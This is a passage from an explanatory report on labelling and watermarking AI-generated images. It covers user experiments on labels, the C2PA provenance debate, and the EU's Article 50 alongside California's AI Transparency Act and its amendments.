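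A label that just mentions AI is simpler, but it may not change what people do. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. All the labels reduced belief in the claim the image supported. But labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

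AI labels also make people doubt accurate content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Labelling a headline "false" lowered ratings three times as much. Participants disliked the headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed AI had written them without human supervision. If people read picture labels the same way, labelling a true photograph for a small AI edit could make it less credible, even if nobody tries to discredit it.

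General warnings can do similar damage. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones.

These experiments used invented feeds, and the participants knew they were in a study. On a real phone, viewers may not open the record. Google Photos shows it in the "About" panel, below details that few people look up. Users ignored company names even when browsers displayed them, which suggests that an optional panel will mainly reach journalists and others who already have a reason to check.

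### Do labels make unlabelled fakes look real?

Lynch and Hanna justify signing all Pixel photos partly by citing the "implied truth effect", which means that if a platform labels some AI images, viewers may assume the others are real. The best-known evidence comes from a paper on fact-checking, *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), in which Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines but not others. In one experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The table shows the results for false headlines.

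| What participants saw | Would share false headlines with a warning | Would share false headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| No labels on any headline | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines and "true" labels on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Warnings greatly reduced sharing of the headlines that had them, but increased sharing of false headlines that didn't. The total effect depends on how many a platform catches. If *L* is the share of false headlines that get a warning, average sharing is

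16.1*L* + 36.2(1 − *L*),

which is below 29.8 only if *L* is more than about 32%. With less than that, the warnings would do more harm than good. The platforms in Indicator's first audit labelled 33% of AI posts, and Instagram labelled 14% in the second. The comparison is only suggestive. People know that fact-checkers verify only a few headlines, but may expect software to label every AI image. The boost to unlabelled items would also probably shrink if viewers rarely saw a label.

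Trusting unlabelled posts more is partly reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and a platform labels 67 of them. Only 33 of the remaining 933 are AI-made, so an unlabelled post is 3.5% likely to be AI, down from 10%. But viewers go wrong if they treat "not AI" as "not deceptive". Suppose ten of the AI posts are attempts to deceive, made with tools that leave no mark, and the platform labels only harmless ones. All ten are then among the 933 unlabelled posts, so the chance that an unlabelled post is a deceptive AI post rises slightly, from 1% to 1.07%, even as viewers trust it more.

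In the experiment's third group, "true" labels removed the effect and slightly reversed it. The labels made it clear that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines. This supports Google's decision to sign photographs as well as AI edits, but a fact-checker's "true" means much more than a camera's signature. A manifest may show that a camera took Ana's picture without showing whether the caption gives the right town. Viewers could easily mistake the camera's signature for a fact-checker's verdict.

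### Politicians who call real evidence fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim the recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such claims the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of her rally near Detroit.

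*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured the dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, then read invented responses, some of which claimed that the story was fake news or a deepfake. These false denials raised support for the politician among both opponents and supporters, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. They worked mainly against written reports and had little effect when participants saw video of the scandal.

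This limits what Content Credentials can do about the problem. Liars benefited most clearly from denying text, which a camera can't sign. People mostly believed video even without credentials. But the experiments predate today's video generators, and viewers who have since seen many realistic fakes may find denials of video more plausible.

A credential would also add little when there are many witnesses. News organisations filmed the crowd at Harris's rally from several angles, so Trump's claim was easy to disprove. A signature matters most when there is only one recording, such as a bystander's video of a police officer hitting someone. But a bystander is less likely than a press photographer to own a phone that signs recordings, or to have turned the feature on.

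### The argument over signing real media

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that platforms will get worse at identifying AI content as it becomes more realistic. He thinks "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", and suggests that camera makers sign pictures at capture (Engadget, *Instagram chief*). By "fingerprint" he means this kind of signature, not the fingerprints used to find lost manifests.

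The first half of his argument is sound, because detectors do badly on new generators. Labelling every AI image at its source has a similar limit. The blog Low Entropy points out that it would require controlling generative models so that nobody could make unmarked content, which it considers infeasible. Anyone with suitable hardware can already run a model whose weights are public. Camera makers can attach credentials to the photos their cameras take without needing forgers to cooperate.

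But Mosseri's proposal moves the work from platforms such as his own to camera makers. Instagram had the lowest score in Indicator's second audit and apparently did not read C2PA metadata. If Instagram doesn't show viewers the manifests that Pixel phones already attach, camera makers have little reason to add more. Instagram could test his idea now by displaying a notice on signed photographs and checking whether anyone uses it.

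The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* argues that adoption is under way. The initiative, which Adobe founded to promote Content Credentials, has more than 6,000 members. It cites the Pixel 10, which it says put provenance in the hands of "millions of people", and Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional video camera that signs its footage. This is real progress in signing media at capture, but the number of members and products is a poor measure of how much published media is signed. IPTC's crawl six months later found almost no signed photographs.

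Sceptics worry that people will expect too much from the records. Rubinlake cites *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, as a warning against exaggerating what these systems can deliver. Apple's launch shows how easily this happens. According to MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026), Apple describes its feature as a way to prove that something actually happened, but it guarantees only that a real iPhone sensor captured the picture at a certain time. A photo of a staged scene would meet that guarantee. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA's technical flaws are too serious for high-stakes uses.

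Signing may also harm people who don't take part, such as those with older phones. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes that the absence of C2PA metadata can count against a picture. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes proposals to extend signing from cameras to "secure" editing software. Those proposals could exclude free programs that anyone can modify, even when the user is honest.

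Signing may not stay voluntary in practice, either. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) recounts a scenario by WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She gave her name and email address when she installed it, and later wants to leak footage anonymously.

Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different uses. A newsroom that checks its own photographers' signatures can benefit before most cameras sign their photos. There is little evidence so far that signatures help ordinary viewers with strangers' pictures on a social network.

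## European and Californian laws that require AI output to be marked

AI companies, platforms and camera makers in Europe and the United States long decided for themselves whether to mark media and whether to show viewers the marks. On 2 August 2026 the European Union and California both began requiring companies to mark what their AI generators produce. California will extend its law to large platforms in 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones in 2028. The new rules should put marks on many more ordinary AI images, but they have little effect on someone who chooses a tool that leaves no mark.

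### Who has to do what under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets different duties for providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, the professionals who use them. Providers must mark their systems' audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Deployers must tell the public when they publish a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered media that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose when AI wrote text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

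If an advertising agency uses an image generator to show a real mayor wading through a flooded street, the EU AI Act requires the company behind the generator to put a mark in the file and the agency to tell viewers that the picture is AI-made. If someone makes the same picture at home for fun, the company must still mark it, but the person has no duty to label it, because the Act does not count private use as deployment. If the picture is obvious satire, the agency can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the joke.

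Providers have to make their marks robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. This limit matters most for text, because paraphrasing can remove a text watermark.

Providers of generators that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. This transitional period covered only the marking duty, so deployers still had to disclose deepfakes from 2 August, whichever system they used. The provider of a generator launched in September had to mark its output from the first day. Nobody has to go back and mark content that was already public before August.

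National authorities enforce Article 50. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### The code of practice

Article 50 doesn't specify what kind of mark to use, but the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, asks providers to combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark as a backup. Companies that sign the providers' section must accept all its commitments, including building a detector for their own output.

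About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, but Indicator counts only 82 that signed the providers' section. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta also accepted the code. If Meta applies the providers' section to its image generator, it will have to add signed metadata where it has so far used an unsigned IPTC field.

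The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate, so companies can show that they comply with the law by following it. Those that don't sign have to show this in some other way, and the Commission warns that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information. This gives cautious companies a good reason to sign, but not those that intend to ignore Article 50 altogether.

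### California's law and its quick rewrite

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. A second law, AB 853, later moved the start from January to August 2026 to match the EU's date, according to National Law Review's *California’s Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026). The original text, in the California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), applied to companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users. They had to:

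- hide a mark in AI-made images, video and audio that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier
- let users add a visible label if they wanted one
- offer a free public tool that checks whether the company's system made or altered a file

The law does not cover text. On 30 September, less than nine weeks after these duties began, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. The amendment removed the million-user threshold, so the law now covers anyone who makes a generator that the public can use in California. Companies no longer have to offer a visible label, and they can send users to another organisation's checking tool instead of building one.

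The hidden mark must now also show whether AI created the content or altered it, and companies don't have to mark minor changes such as cropping or brightening. Both rules could help Ana. If an official uses AI to erase a traffic sign from her flood picture, an accurate mark will label the picture as altered, making it harder to use the mark as proof that AI invented the flood. The exemption for cropping is less clearly right, because a crop can mislead by removing half the scene.

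The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), objected to the removal of the visible label, saying that such labels are the easiest way for a consumer to see where content came from. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic. The experiments on the implied truth effect give his argument some support. The label was optional, and somebody planning to deceive people would not have chosen it, so removing it probably did little harm.

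The two sets of rules now look like this:

| Who | EU, under Article 50 | California, under the AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI generators | Mark audio, images, video and text | Mark images, video and audio; provide a free checking tool |
| Professionals who publish AI content | Disclose deepfakes and some text | No duty |
| Large platforms | No duty | Read, display and keep standard marks, from January 2027 |
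| Sites that host downloadable models | No duty | Not knowingly offer generators that don't mark, from January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras and phones | No duty | Mark recordings by default on new devices, from January 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

### Thirteen companies and six detectors

In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS tested whether companies were providing the checking tools. They chose thirteen companies that appeared to have enough traffic to fall under California's original threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and TikTok. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

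These results are worse than they may sound, because a company checking its own output only has to find a mark it added itself, while general detectors have to judge the pixels. When a company's tool misses the company's own image, either the generator didn't add a mark, the mark got lost, or the tool failed to read it. Under either law, the company is supposed to fix any of these problems.

The test took place within weeks of the deadline, and some companies may have caught up since. Under EU law, existing generators still had until December to comply. California gave no such extension, and the companies had known about its requirement since 2024.

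Even if every company had a perfect detector, a journalist with a suspicious picture might have to try a dozen of them. A positive result would be useful, but if all twelve were negative, the picture could still have come from a thirteenth generator. Shared tools, which SB 1000 allows, would save time but would still miss pictures from generators they don't cover.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the California law. If the lack of a detector counts as one violation a day, a company without one for a year would face about $1.8 million in penalties, which a large AI company could treat as a minor expense. The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. California's penalty could be much larger if courts counted every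 unmarked image as a violation.

### Generators that leave no mark

Both laws depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. A company such as OpenAI or Google runs its image model on its own servers and can mark each file before the customer receives it. Users of an open-weight model download it and run it on their own computers, where they can change the software. In the original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a user could turn off the watermark by disabling one line of code. Developers can train a model to produce the watermark as part of the image, which makes the watermark harder to remove, but a user can still weaken it by training the model further.

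The EU's marking duty applies to AI systems, including free and open-source ones, but the Commission notes that it doesn't directly bind companies that supply only the underlying model. A start-up that builds an app on a downloaded model must mark the app's output, but there is no app company to add the mark when a fraudster runs the same model at home.

California goes further by also regulating distribution. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly provide a generator that doesn't mark its output. This could make unmarked generators harder to find, and casual users may give up the search. But the rule doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and websites abroad may ignore it.

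The licensing rules in California's SB 1000, as enacted, require a company to act within 72 hours if it learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the company's generator so that it no longer complies (CalMatters, 2026). The company can end the licence or formally notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using it. But the company does not have to monitor its licensees, and it will rarely know what an anonymous person has done with a downloaded model.

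Stricter labelling could also push deceivers towards tools that don't mark their output. Suppose 600 people each try to pass off an AI image as a photograph, using a generator that marks its images. A platform that labels two thirds of marked images, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did with test posts in March, would label 400 of the fakes. If a new law raised the rate to 95%, it would label 570. But if half of the 600 people responded by switching to a generator that doesn't mark its images, the platform would label only 285, fewer than before the law.

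Such a large shift seems unlikely at first, because many people who post misleading AI images are careless or joking and won't install new software to avoid a label. Organised fraudsters and propagandists will install it. The laws are therefore likely to work best on the fakes made with the least effort, which may well be most of them, and worst on the most carefully planned ones.

### What platforms and cameras can add

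Platforms can preserve and display existing marks, although they can't add one that a generator left out. AB 2713, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000, revised the duties that platforms must meet from 1 January 2027. According to the enacted text on CalMatters (2026), large platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data, show users whether the data identifies AI or a camera as the source, and let users inspect it. They also may not knowingly strip this data from uploaded or downloaded files if keeping it is technically feasible.

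Indicator's audits found that some platforms read only one of the two common kinds of mark. Under the new rule, ignoring a widely used standard would be a violation. The law covers social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. It doesn't cover newspapers' own websites, so Ana's picture could keep its manifest on Instagram but lose it on the website of the newspaper that published it.

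The rule also covers only data that follow, or are compatible with, widely adopted standards, so platforms can probably ignore a watermark that only its maker's software can read. A screenshot of an AI image might then carry an intact watermark and still appear without a label. Becker's bill tries to prevent this by requiring generators' marks to work with recognised standards, but it will help only if watermarking companies agree on a shared way to read watermarks.

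China and India require more of platforms than California does. Since September 2025, Chinese platforms have had to check uploads for hidden marks, and to label content as suspected AI if they find other signs that AI made it. Since February 2026, large social networks in India have had to ask users whether an upload is AI-made and use technical measures to check the answer. These rules can cover content from a generator that leaves no mark, but they require platforms to judge the content itself, which causes many false alarms when fakes are rare. California only requires platforms to read marks, so platforms there will miss more fakes but wrongly accuse fewer people.

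From 2028, California will require new cameras and phones to record by default the manufacturer, model and time in each photo, video or sound recording, as far as this is technically feasible and fits a widely adopted standard. This rule doesn't depend on forgers' cooperation. Apple's Reference mode might not satisfy it, since owners have to select the mode and it apparently isn't based on C2PA.

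The effect will be slow because people keep phones for years. Suppose every phone sold from January 2028 signs its pictures, and everyone replaces their phone every four years. Half of all phones would sign by the start of 2030, so a missing signature would only double the odds that a picture is fake. By the start of 2031 three quarters would sign, and the odds would rise fourfold. This assumes signatures survive until viewers see the pictures and forgers can't obtain any. California can regulate only devices for sale in the state, though manufacturers are unlikely to make a separate phone for it. Utah has passed a similar camera rule that also starts in 2028, and Washington's provenance law takes effect in February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026).

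### Compelled speech

American law limits the government's power to make people say things, and courts have blocked two of California's laws on election deepfakes. One required platforms to remove or label certain content before elections, and the other banned people from distributing some kinds of deceptive election material. Bloomberg Law reported in June that the Trump administration, which opposes most state regulation of AI, might also challenge the transparency law. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that advertisers said a separate California law, on AI performers in advertisements, "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

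The transparency law demands less than the blocked election laws did. It doesn't ban any content or make people who use the generator say anything. It requires a company to attach plain facts about its product, which American courts generally accept more readily than a forced opinion. The rule for platforms is more open to the objection that it compels speech, because it makes companies display information on their own services. Platforms can argue that they never wanted to make the statement, and the state can answer that they are only passing on what the file already contains.

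### Privacy and disability

A hidden mark doesn't have to name the person who made an image, and California's checking tools must not reveal personal information without that person's consent. The tools' operators also can't keep more data about their users than the law requires. But each mark includes a unique identifier. If a company records which customer generated each image, it could use the identifier to find the customer, and a court could order it to do so. Requiring companies to delete these records after a short time would reduce the risk, but also make it harder to trace someone who had made a fraudulent or abusive deepfake.

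Marks can also misdescribe people who speak through AI. Disability Rights California told the Assembly committee that people with conditions such as ALS may use an AI voice because they have lost their own. A mark on their recordings could make their own words look synthetic and could disclose their disability. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, and companies that falsely claim the exemption face a $50,000 penalty. After that, the mark will have to state whether the system is assistive. This addresses the concern about words looking synthetic but makes the disclosure problem worse, since anyone who reads the mark can guess that the speaker has a disability. A permanent exemption would protect these speakers better, but as Becker feared, scammers could exploit it by cloning voices with software sold as an aid.

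### Cost

Large AI companies have raised few objections to the principle of marking AI output. The committee's analysis listed no registered opposition to SB 1000 in June. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, supported the bill but asked for an exemption for business customers. It also argued that licensees should be directly responsible for complying, so that developers don't have to police them. The final version partly adopted this by requiring licensees to fix their systems or stop using them.

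The cost may fall hardest on people who had no obligations before September. A student who puts a small image generator online is now a covered provider and faces the same $5,000 daily penalty as Google, or $35,000 after a week. The student can use someone else's checking tool and free software for writing C2PA manifests, so complying need not be expensive. But a hidden mark must also be extremely hard to remove, to the extent feasible. A manifest alone is easy to remove, so the student would probably need a watermark too.

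There is a reasonable case for covering small generators, because a fraudster can use them as easily as famous ones. If California's penalty grew with a company's revenue, as the EU's maximum fine does, the law could keep covering small generators without ruining a student who runs one or letting a large company off lightly.
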